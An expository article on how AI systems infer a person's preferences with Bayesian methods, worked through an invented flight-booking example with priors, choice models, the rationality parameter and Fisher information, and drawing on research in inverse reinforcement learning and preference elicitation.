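# Uncertainty about inferred preferences: how evidence narrows it, how reuse distorts it, and how to act on it

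## What it means to be uncertain about someone's preferences

An AI system has preference uncertainty when it acts for a person without knowing exactly how that person ranks the possible outcomes. For example, a travel assistant may have every fare and timetable but not know how much its user would pay to arrive an hour earlier. The standard approach, which comes from statistics, is to assign a probability to each thing the person might want and revise those probabilities as the person chooses, demonstrates or says something. The unknown quantity that determines how the person ranks outcomes is called the preference parameter, written θ. It can be a single number, such as the dollar value of an hour saved, or a long list of weights.

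Systems infer θ because preferences are hard for a designer to write down. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, the designer has to write them as a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer can reward the car for closing the difference in speed with the traffic, but keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind takes more terms, and someone has to tune each of them against the others. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse difficulty. A system trained this way is indifferent to whatever the reward function leaves out, so the designer must also specify everything it should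 not do. People forget most of these prohibitions because the world around them is already arranged to satisfy them.

Asking people about their preferences works only up to a point. Decision analysts have long used the standard gamble, a question designed to put a number on one outcome. An interviewer describes a health condition and offers an imaginary pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills painlessly, then varies p until the patient's answer changes. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) worked on decisions about prenatal testing, where more than 70 distinct outcomes remained after they had excluded the impossible and very unlikely ones. An interview covering all of them would be too long for anyone to sit through. Different questioning techniques also give very different results for the same person, and people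 err most often near the point where they are indifferent. Chajewska and her co-authors concluded that eliciting a person's exact utility function (the number that person would attach to each outcome) is virtually impossible, and that systems should be designed on the assumption that they will never have it.

### Prior, choice model, posterior

Before it sees any evidence, the system needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible value of θ. It also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice the person might make, for each value of θ. The choice model is an assumption. A traveller who takes the cheap flight may care little about time, may have misread the screen, or may like spending time in airports, and the click alone isn't enough to tell which. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody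 can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming how the two are related, and that in real people this relation can be very complicated.

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the choice model. If c is the choice the person made, then

$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The system multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have chosen c, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over θ after the choice is observed. A value of θ gains probability if it makes c more likely than c was on average under the prior, and loses probability if it makes c less likely. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next choice.

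### A traveller with three possible values of time

In an invented example, an assistant books flights for a traveller who values an hour saved at θ dollars, where θ is 10, 30 or 50. The assistant initially assigns probability 1/3 to each value. The traveller can choose between two flights, one of which costs 40 dollars more and saves an hour. The more expensive flight is worth θ − 40 dollars more to the traveller than the cheaper one. This difference is −30, −10 or +10 dollars, depending on θ.

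A traveller who never made mistakes would take the more expensive flight if θ were 50 and the cheaper one if it were 10 or 30. People do make mistakes, so the choice model gives the more expensive flight a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β(θ − 40))). The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the option they prefer. With β at 0.05 per dollar, the probability is 0.18 if θ is 10, 0.38 if it is 30, and 0.62 if it is 50.

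Now the traveller takes the dearer flight, once. The whole update fits in a small table.

| Value of an hour (θ) | Prior | Probability of the dearer flight | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.061 | 0.15 |
| 30 dollars | 0.333 | 0.38 | 0.126 | 0.32 |
| 50 dollars | 0.333 | 0.62 | 0.207 | 0.53 |

The products sum to 0.394, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The mean of the distribution rises from 30 dollars to about 37. If the traveller had taken the cheaper flight instead, the same arithmetic would have given probabilities of 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21, with a mean of about 25.

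This shift is appropriately modest. Under the choice model, a traveller who values an hour at only 10 dollars still buys the more expensive ticket almost one time in five, so a single purchase cannot rule out such a low value. Observing more choices would normally narrow the distribution further, a process called contraction.

### What a single best guess leaves out

If the assistant kept only the most probable value, 50 dollars, and discarded the rest of the distribution, it would book the more expensive flight next time, since paying 40 dollars to save an hour would seem worthwhile. But the posterior probability of that value is only a little above one half. If θ is really 30, the traveller loses 10 dollars on the booking, and if it is 10, the loss is 30. Averaged over the three cases, weighted by their probabilities, the more expensive flight costs the traveller about 2.50 dollars more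 than it is worth, so the assistant would be booking the wrong flight.

Keeping the mean would fix this booking, since 37 is less than 40, but the mean alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. No traveller in the example values an hour at 37 dollars, and a mean of 37 could reflect either near-certainty that θ is close to 37 or a wide spread around it.

An assistant that stores only its best guess loses the information about how confident it should be. Suppose one assistant has the posterior in the table, with 0.53 on 50 dollars, and another has watched the same traveller for months and puts 0.98 there. Both would give 50 dollars as their best guess. But a person would say "probably" in the first case and "surely" in the second, and in the first case would be more likely to check with the traveller before buying an expensive, non-refundable ticket.

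### Not knowing θ, and not knowing the next choice

Suppose the assistant learns from a reliable source that θ, the traveller's value of time, is 50. It still cannot be sure which flight the traveller will pick, because the choice model gives the cheaper one a probability of 0.38. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the traveller's choices, and more evidence about θ would not reduce it.

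Predictions combine both kinds of uncertainty. At the start, the assistant expects the traveller to choose the more expensive flight with probability 0.39, the average of 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62. Not knowing θ accounts for about 14 percent of the variance of that prediction, and the other 86 percent would remain if θ were known. An assistant that learned θ exactly would therefore know far better what the traveller wants, but would be only slightly better at predicting the next click. This makes predictive accuracy a rather crude measure of how much a system has learned about someone's preferences.

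An observer can also mistake erratic choices for uncertain preferences. Under this choice model, a traveller with a fixed value of 50 dollars would take the more expensive flight 62 times in 100 on average. An observer might conclude from that record that the traveller has no settled view about time and money. Telling erratic choices apart from uncertain preferences depends on having β roughly right.

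### Where the method comes from

One of the approach's two origins is preference elicitation in decision analysis, the practice of asking people what they value in order to advise them. Chajewska and her co-authors were reacting to a clinical habit of using one "universal" utility function for every patient, which had led clinicians to recommend prenatal testing to all women above 35. In their model, the best course depended considerably on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. They proposed treating each patient's utilities as random variables. The prior would come from databases of other people's utilities, which many medical informatics centres already held for cost-benefit studies, and each answer the patient gave would update it.

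Their program treated a patient's answer to a standard gamble as if it could not be wrong, keeping only the part of the distribution consistent with it, although they had cited evidence of error. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, addressed this by keeping the distribution over utility functions separate from a response model, which allows fixed probabilities for a mistaken yes and a mistaken no. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the underlying state, here what the user wants, cannot be seen directly.) With such a model, one careless answer lowers the probability of the truth without ruling it out. Boutilier also assumed that the user's utilities stay the same throughout, so that questions reveal them without changing them. The flight example makes the same assumption about θ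 but treats mistakes differently. The error rates in Boutilier's simple version are the same for easy and hard questions, while the flight traveller goes against their own preference 18 percent of the time when 30 dollars are at stake and 38 percent when only 10 are. The traveller's error rates are closer to the pattern of errors near indifference.

The other origin is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour instead of answers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set the problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, and found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, which they called degeneracy. The extreme case, as Arora and Doshi note, is a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng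 and Russell used a heuristic that still returned a single reward function, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy (the rule linking situations to actions) from inferior policies.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the problem typically contains too little information to determine a single answer. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a particular state. It may value that state, or either of two others that it reaches from there by chance, and its behaviour is consistent with all three explanations. They therefore put a prior on reward functions and computed a posterior. In their choice model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, and a parameter α, which plays the same role as β in the flight example, represents how much one trusts the observed expert to choose well. They also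 proved that when the expert behaves optimally and the system knows the full policy, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. That algorithm discards the rest of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir add that posteriors over rewards usually have several peaks, so the highest one can represent them poorly.

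In the flight example, the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum of three products, but for a reward function over hundreds of states it is infeasible to compute. The researchers avoided computing it by drawing samples from the posterior, which requires only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using deliberately imperfect agents. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than the earlier algorithm's did, and led to better policies. Because the agents were simulated and the researchers had generated the rewards themselves, the result supports the inference procedure but doesn't show whether people choose in the way it assumes.

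In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) formulated inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation. They put a prior on the agent's reliability as well as on its rewards, instead of fixing the reliability in advance. In their experiments, they could recover an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent did a poor job of satisfying them, and then compute a policy that satisfied them better. Being able to improve on the agent's behavior is much of the appeal of inferring what someone wants instead of copying what they do.

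Recent systems apply the same update to richer evidence. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a flight-booking agent that uses what the user says when asking for a flight to update its posterior over θ, here a set of weights on features such as carrier and price. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the prior encodes how preferences are correlated across a population, so an answer about one criterion also shifts the predictions for criteria the system never asked about.

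*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a flight-recommendation task, the nearest real counterpart to the invented traveller. A simulated user has fixed weights on departure time, duration, stops and price, each weight taking one of five values. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user always picks the flight with the highest utility, so the choices contain no noise. Even so, the ideal Bayesian assistant used as the benchmark does not always recommend the flight the user wants, because of errors in its beliefs about the weights. The paper also includes versions in which some of the user's choices are random. The ideal assistant's beliefs mostly recover by the fifth round after one random choice,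 but it remains uncertain after three.

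## Choosing the prior and the model of how people choose

Before the flight assistant could learn anything, its designer had to decide which values a traveller might place on an hour, how probable each value was at the start, and how often a traveller with a given value would choose badly. Evidence can correct a poor prior, but it cannot add a hypothesis that the designer left out. It can correct the model of mistakes only if the designer has allowed the assistant to revise that model.

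### Which preferences are possible at all

Suppose the traveller values an hour at 70 dollars. The assistant's list stops at 50, so 70 has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so that probability stays at zero whatever the traveller does. With β at 0.05, this traveller takes the more expensive flight about eight times in ten. After exactly eight such choices in ten, the assistant puts probability 0.95 on 50 dollars, just as it would if 50 were correct. It will then turn down a 60-dollar surcharge to save an hour, which the traveller would happily have paid.

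A short list of candidate weights and skill levels makes the arithmetic easy, but it can leave out the true ones. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) tested the effect of this in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*. Their simulated people steer a robot across a map with preferred roads and zones to avoid, and the robot infers how much each person cares about five features of the route. Regret (the loss in value from acting on the inferred weights instead of the true ones) was about six times as large when the person's true weights and skill were missing from the robot's list as when they were on it. A longer list helped a little when the truth was missing and hurt a little when it was present, probably because more candidates then predicted the same path. Searching the whole continuous range took four times as long as using a list. When the truth was missing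 from the list, using the list led to about 2.5 times as much regret as the search, though the search returned only a single estimate instead of a distribution.

The usual compromise is a weighted sum of features. A flight's value might be one weight times its price, plus another times its duration, plus another times its number of stops, and θ is then the list of weights. Every choice between two flights gives information about all other flights, because they share the same few weights. Leaving out a feature brings back the zero-probability problem in a less visible form, because it amounts to being certain that the feature's weight is zero. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that accepts this limitation deliberately. It finds a small number of preference dimensions that it can describe in plain sentences, and fits its model using only those dimensions of the underlying representation.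 People can then read and correct what the system has inferred, but the system cannot represent preferences outside those dimensions.

A flexible function, such as a neural network, can represent the preferences of a traveller who doesn't mind a long journey but hates landing after midnight, even if no one thought to include midnight as a feature. But Carreno-Medrano and colleagues note that the search space is so large that inference may need very many observations. For one person and a few dozen choices, a weighted sum over a long list of features seems better.

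### Where the prior comes from

Even a flat prior commits the system to an assumption, because someone has to choose its range. A flat prior over 10, 30 and 50 dollars has a mean of 30, and one over 0 to 500 dollars has a mean of 250. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared priors on seven datasets of people's choices, testing each on 100 people whose choices had been held back. Its uninformed prior centred every weight on zero, so it treated a person as equally likely to enjoy high prices or dislike them. On a Swiss survey about trains, this prior predicted the chosen option 26 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for random guessing. Averaging over the weights favours options with extreme attributes, because such an option comes out far ahead under about half of the possible weights, while a middling option seldom comes first.

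If other people have already made similar choices, the designer can fit a distribution of weights across that population and use it as the prior for each new person. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayes model, and Chajewska and her co-authors used medical databases for the same purpose. A population prior also captures how the weights are correlated and how much people differ, and in these tests it was nearly always the best prior. But it requires choices from comparable people on the same task, which a new product doesn't have.

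A language model can serve as a substitute. Arcanjo and colleagues described the task and the person to one (say, a woman commuting second class on a middling income) and asked how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. They converted the answer into weights and placed a bell curve around them. An earlier method, *AutoElicit* (2024), also prompts a language model to act as a domain expert, but it takes the uncertainty from the model too, by prompting it for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The results below are from the comparison by Arcanjo and colleagues, before the system has any data on the new person's choices. Every prior except the uninformed one uses facts about the person, such as age.

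| Prior | London trips: accuracy | London trips: log-loss | Credit cards: accuracy | Credit cards: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 21.6% | 1.405 | 51.0% | 0.693 |
| *AutoElicit* | 45.7% | 1.453 | 65.7% | 0.762 |
| *Agentic-Priors* | 61.9% | 1.128 | 62.7% | 0.672 |
| Population | 78.3% | 0.625 | 74.5% | 0.548 |

Log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the option the person chose, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. On credit cards, *AutoElicit* picks the right offer far more often than the uninformed prior but has a worse log-loss, which suggests that its stated standard deviations were too small. The researchers had the same problem with their own method. When they asked the language model for a plausible range around each answer, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from choices as fast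 as it did with a spread they had set by hand. Asking eight times and using the scatter of the answers worked no better, because the scatter mostly reflects randomness in how the model generates text.

A language model seems usable for setting the centre of a prior but is, for now, a poor source for its width. Judged by log-loss, a prior centred this way matched a population prior fitted to between 6 and 40 surveyed people, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, about car buyers in China, it did worse than the uninformed prior. On three of the seven datasets, a single observed choice eliminated its advantage in accuracy. Most of its value came from information about the task, and facts about the individual added little outside a couple of datasets. A designer who can survey 25 people would do better to survey them than to rely on a language model for the prior.

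The person can also supply part of the prior. In *From Weights to Words*, the system follows each choice by showing sentences that describe what it would infer, and the person affirms or edits them. The system turns the person's affirmations and edits into a bell curve over the weights and combines it with the choices.

### Deriving the choice model

The choice model in the flight example came without a justification. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from the idea that people settle for good enough. Let a person choose an option c from a set C, where each option has reward r(c). A perfect chooser always gets the largest reward. Suppose instead that the person falls short of it by ε on average. Many probability distributions over the options have that average, and the derivation selects the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that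 builds in no further assumption about the person. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c P(c) = 1, \quad \sum_c P(c)\,r(c) = \max_c r(c) - \varepsilon$$

Attach a multiplier λ to the first constraint and β to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero. This gives −log P(c) − 1 + λ + βr(c) = 0, so P(c) is proportional to exp(βr(c)). Dividing by the sum over all options gives the Boltzmann model:

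$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Choosing a value for the rationality parameter β is therefore equivalent to choosing an average shortfall. At β = 0.05, a traveller who values an hour at 50 dollars takes the wrong flight 38 percent of the time and loses 10 dollars each time, an average shortfall of 3.78 dollars per booking. At β = 0.2, the average shortfall is 1.19 dollars. Choices become random as β goes to zero and perfect as it goes to infinity.

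With two options, dividing top and bottom by the first exponential leaves

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, commonly used in reward learning from comparisons. Substituting θ − 40 for the difference in reward gives the formula from the flight example. Rewards in that example are measured in dollars, which fixes their scale. When rewards have no natural unit, doubling all of them and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

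Economists derive the same formula differently, and Arcanjo and colleagues follow their approach. Each option gets its reward plus an independent random term from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. The random term stands for anything not included in the model. For example, the traveller who takes the slow flight may have a friend on board. The choice probabilities are identical under both readings, but a choice that goes against θ is a mistake under the first, and a good assistant would correct it, while under the second it may be exactly what the traveller wants.

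### How β sets the weight of one choice

Take the same purchase as before, one dearer flight, with the same flat prior, and change only β.

| β per dollar | Probability of the dearer flight if θ is 10, 30, 50 | Posterior on 10, 30, 50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 31 dollars |
| 0.05 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.53 | 37 dollars |
| 0.2 | 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 | 48 dollars |

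(In the last row the three probabilities happen to add up to almost one, so the posterior probabilities are nearly the same.) The purchase favours 50 dollars over 10 by odds of 1.2 to 1 in the first row, 3.4 to 1 in the second and about 356 to 1 in the third. After seeing the same single purchase, an assistant that assumes β = 0.2 will book the more expensive flight next time, because its posterior mean is now above 40, while the other two will book the cheaper one.

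If β is infinite, as Chajewska and her co-authors in effect assumed in their program, a single mistaken choice can permanently rule out the true θ. If β is finite but too high, the inference goes wrong more gradually, by becoming more confident than the evidence warrants.

### Corrections, words and silence as choices

People reveal what they want in many ways besides choosing from an explicit list. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann model covers most of them once the designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into behaviour by the system, so that the option can be given a reward. For a comparison, both the set and the rule are obvious. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done, though nobody lists the alternatives. Someone who pushes a robot arm aside has chosen one of all possible pushes,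 and the rule translates that push into the arm's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point.

A person who can switch a system off can also choose to do nothing, so doing nothing is evidence too. Suppose the assistant says it will book the more expensive flight, or the cheaper one if the traveller objects. If the traveller says nothing, the formula treats this as choosing the more expensive flight, and at β = 0.05 the probability of 50 dollars rises to 0.53, as it did after a click. That increase is too large if the traveller might not have read the message. Jeon and colleagues give each type of feedback its own β and multiply the resulting probabilities, assuming the observations are independent once the reward is known. If a click at β = 0.05 has raised the probability of 50 dollars to 0.53, a silence at β = 0.01 then raises it only to 0.56.

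Language can be modeled as a choice among the things the person might have said. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so, and a model that includes this alternative sentence can be used to infer that the person did not want that. The type of feedback can be informative in the same way. If someone hits the off switch instead of making a correction, this suggests that a small adjustment would not have been enough.

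The weak point is the set of options. As the paper acknowledges, a designer who can only imagine the options may get them wrong, and the formula is sensitive to them. If the traveller's screen also showed a third flight, identical in price and time to the cheap one, the model would give a traveller with θ at 50 a probability of 0.45 of buying the dearer flight, down from 0.62, even though a duplicate gives the traveller no reason to choose differently. If the traveller bought the dearer flight anyway, the probability that θ is 50 dollars would become 0.58 instead of 0.53. Such effects are hard to notice with demonstrations, where there can be thousands of alternatives.

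### Inferring β together with θ

A designer who doesn't know β can put a prior on it too and update it together with θ. This works only if the options vary. If the traveller always faces the same pair of flights and picks the more expensive one 62 percent of the time, then θ = 50 with β = 0.05, θ = 42.50 with β = 0.2, and θ = 90 with β = 0.01 all fit equally well. If the surcharge varies, the designer can infer θ from the surcharge at which the traveller is equally likely to pick either flight, and β from how sharply the choice probabilities change around that point.

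Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested joint inference in the map simulations. (Their β is a temperature, so a low value means an expert, the reverse of the usage here.) They ran 300 cases, each with 20 journeys by a simulated person of high, medium or low skill. One robot inferred weights and skill together. Another assumed a fixed skill level, which the researchers deliberately set to the wrong group, and its regret was about 100 times as large. This compares joint inference with a gross error, so it doesn't show how much harm a β that is off by a third would do. But treating a novice as an expert is a common error of this kind. The robot that inferred both could usually place a person in the right skill group within five journeys, but it needed about 15 to estimate the weights.

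They also applied the method to six real people who had each steered a simulated robot through a warehouse once, after drawing their own map of preferred roads and restricted areas. Nobody knew these people's true preferences, so the researchers could check only that the inferred weights were plausible, for instance that the best path under them resembled the person's own path with fewer detours. For one participant, the posterior had two peaks, one corresponding to a skilled driver who didn't care about using the preferred roads and the other to an unskilled driver who didn't care about avoiding the restricted areas. The averages the researchers reported for this participant lie between the peaks, so they describe neither driver.

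### Weighing words against corrections

Setting a separate β for each type of feedback is still crude, because some remarks are clear and others are vague. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) let the weight vary with each remark. Their system learns from a person who physically corrects a robot or a car while speaking. A physical correction is precise but ambiguous, because steering away from a traffic cone, for example, also changes the car's lane. They considered it infeasible to model how people produce free speech, so they use a language model to interpret each remark and treat the interpretation as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants.

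For each feature, the language model states whether the remark concerns it, how much its weight should change (μ), and how confident it is. The system converts confidence into a variance σ², small when confidence is high. It also sets a precision Λ, which holds the old weight in place and is low for the features the person mentioned. If ΔΦ is the change in the feature that the physical correction produced, the new weight is

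$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}\,\Delta\Phi + \frac{1}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}\,\mu$$

For example, Λ might be 1 for a feature the person mentioned and 100 for one they did not. For the mentioned feature, if the remark was clear and σ² is 0.1, the system multiplies μ by 0.91 and the physical change by 0.09. If the remark was vague and σ² is 9, the factors are 0.1 and 0.9. For the unmentioned feature, neither μ nor the physical change moves the weight much.

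In a simulated driving task with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with both language and physical corrections, and 0.59 with physical corrections alone. With a simulated robot arm, the gain was smaller: the error was 0.044 with both and 0.102 with physical corrections alone. In both settings, a version that updated on language alone did about as well as the full system, although its language model still received a description of the physical correction. The simulated remarks, such as "avoid the obstacle", corresponded clearly to features.

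Real people gave less tidy input. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, and they often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no feature. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The full system still produced lower error than language alone (p = 0.015) or corrections alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. These results are modest, since only 15 people took part. The researchers had also shown participants what behaviour to teach, so the study tested how well people could convey a given preference, not how well the system could discover their own.

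The method assumes that the language model's confidence is roughly right, which Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge they did not formally test. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen a different model's stated ranges 16-fold on a different question, which is still a reason for caution. If the language model's confidence in its interpretation is too high, σ² is too small, and the update gives almost no weight to the person's steering.

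## How evidence narrows the posterior, and what it never settles

As the flight assistant observes more bookings, its posterior usually narrows. But some bookings narrow it many times more than others, and some facts about the traveller stay uncertain however many bookings there are.

### Updating one choice at a time

Suppose the traveller takes the dearer flight on one trip and the cheaper flight on the next. If the two choices are independent once θ is fixed, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, and Bayes' rule becomes

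$$P(\theta \mid c_1, c_2) \propto P(c_2 \mid \theta)\,P(c_1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The assistant can process the choices in turn, using the first posterior as the second prior, or it can multiply the original prior by both probabilities at once. Both methods give the same posterior, because dividing by a sum after the first choice rescales every value of θ by the same factor. Reversing the order of the choices doesn't change the posterior either. In the three-value example, the posterior probabilities are 0.24 for 10 dollars, 0.38 for 30 and 0.38 for 50. The probabilities for 30 and 50 are equal because the 40-dollar premium is halfway between those values.

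Independence here means that someone who already knew θ could not use one choice to predict the next. The assistant doesn't know θ, so past choices do help it predict the next one. After five purchases of the more expensive flight, the probability it assigns to the same choice next time has risen from 0.39 to 0.60. Choices that share another cause, such as a month of travelling with a sick child, are dependent even when θ is known, so multiplying their probabilities would overstate the evidence.

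An assistant that updates in this way can delete the old choices and keep only the posterior, as long as the choice model stays the same. If the designer later corrects β from 0.05 to 0.2, the assistant needs the original choices to recompute the posterior.

### The information in one choice

Now let θ take any value, not just 10, 30 or 50. If the more expensive flight saves h hours and costs an extra m dollars, the traveller buys it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(hθ − m))).

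A choice is informative about θ if nearby values of θ give it noticeably different probabilities. The slope of the logarithm of its probability, as θ changes, measures this. For the dearer flight the slope is βh(1 − p), and for the cheaper one it is −βhp. Squaring each slope and weighting it by the probability of that choice gives

$$p\,[\beta h(1-p)]^2 + (1-p)\,[\beta h p]^2 = (\beta h)^2\, p(1-p)$$

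Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. With a flat prior and n similar choices, the posterior's standard deviation is roughly 1/√(n × information), so halving it takes four times as many choices. For an evenly balanced choice with one hour at stake and β at 0.05, the information is 0.0025 × 0.25, or 0.000625. The standard deviation is then about 40/√n dollars, which is 10 dollars after 16 choices and 4 dollars after 100.

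The table shows how much the question matters, for a traveller who values an hour at 50 dollars.

| Hours saved | Premium | Probability of the dearer flight | Choices needed for a standard deviation of 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 dollars | 0.50 | 16 |
| 1 | 40 dollars | 0.62 | 17 |
| 1 | 20 dollars | 0.82 | 27 |
| 1 | 109 dollars | 0.05 | 85 |
| 2 | 100 dollars | 0.50 | 4 |

A question that the traveller answers the same way 95 percent of the time carries about a fifth of the information of a balanced one. Small imbalances lose little information, which helps because writing a perfectly balanced question would require already knowing θ. The fourfold gain from doubling the hours in the last row assumes that the traveller's mistakes stay the same size in dollars when the stakes double. If the mistakes grew in proportion to the stakes, β would halve and the gain would disappear.

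A more reliable traveller's choices can be less informative. The answer to a balanced question carries 16 times as much information when β is 0.2 as when it is 0.05. But when the premium is 30 dollars away from θ, the traveller with β at 0.2 almost never errs, and each choice carries only about a quarter as much information as one from the less reliable traveller.

A bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 20 dollars adds as much information as four balanced choices. It lowers the posterior standard deviation after 16 choices from 10 dollars to about 8.9. After 100 choices the prior makes almost no difference, lowering the standard deviation from 4 dollars to 3.9.

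### What a large number of choices guarantees

The 40/√n rule comes from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a bell curve as observations accumulate. The curve is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed choices most probable, and the Fisher information determines its width. Two designers who start from different priors therefore end up with nearly the same posterior, and an interval with 95 percent of the posterior probability contains the true θ in about 95 percent of repeated trials.

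The guarantee requires the choice model to be correct for some value of θ and the prior to have positive, continuous density around that value. θ must be a list of fixed, finite length whose numbers can vary continuously. It must be possible to tell the true value from others with enough data, and the Fisher information must not be zero in any direction. The usual proofs also require the choice probabilities to change smoothly with θ. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the technical smoothness conditions when the logarithms of both the likelihood and the prior are concave (curving downwards everywhere). The flight model with a bell-curve prior meets this condition if β is known. The theorem does not cover the three-value version because its θ cannot vary continuously. If the true value is one of the three, the posterior concentrates on that value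 instead of forming a bell curve.

The theorem doesn't specify how many choices are enough. If the traveller has taken the more expensive flight every time, those choices suggest a lower limit for θ but no upper one, and only the prior keeps the estimate from becoming enormous, so a bell curve describes the posterior poorly. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) recounts that Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theorem in 2012 to models that are wrong, where the posterior can still contract to a bell curve, though possibly around the wrong value.

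### When the spread grows

Evidence narrows the posterior on average, but a surprising choice can widen it. In the three-value example, the standard deviation starts at 16.3 dollars. After five purchases of the more expensive flight, the probability of 50 dollars is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 5.6. If the traveller then takes the cheaper flight, the probability of 30 dollars rises from 0.08 to 0.12 and the standard deviation rises to 6.9. A sixth purchase of the more expensive flight would have lowered it to 4.4.

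The average never goes up, because of an identity called the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = E[\text{Var}(\theta \mid c)] + \text{Var}(E[\theta \mid c])$$

The variance before a choice equals the expected variance after it plus the variance of the new mean. Since the variance of the new mean can't be negative, a choice can't raise the variance on average. Before the sixth booking, the variance is 30.9. The assistant gives probability 0.60 to the more expensive flight, which would lower the variance to 19.0, and 0.40 to the cheaper one, which would raise it to 47.6. The weighted average is 30.3, so the assistant expects to learn a little even though there is a 40 percent chance that it will end up less certain. An unexpected choice is a good reason to be less sure, so an increase of this kind does not indicate a fault in the system.

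### Decisions near the tipping point

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies decision makers who are unsure of the facts but make no random mistakes. In its running example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor works out from records and tests the probability q that the patient is having one. If treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack carries a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is carries a loss of 1 − c, the best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor with c at 0.2 considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

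An observer who knows q for each patient can infer c from where the decisions switch. If the doctor treats a patient with q at 0.25 and sends home one with q at 0.15, then c lies between those numbers. Only further patients in that gap can narrow it. Laidlaw and Russell proved that an estimate within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, requires no more than

$$m = \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

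decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases around c. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c within 0.05 with 95 percent probability. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the number is about 740. They also proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero. Every doctor treats the obvious heart attacks and sends the obviously healthy home, so the decisions are the same for every value of c and no algorithm can recover it. The p(1 − p) term in the flight example has a similar effect, since choices that anyone would make reveal little about the person making them. But halving the error takes only twice as many decisions for the doctor, compared with four times as many for the flight traveller. Each decision by a doctor who never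 errs sets a definite limit on c, while the traveller's mistakes have to average out.

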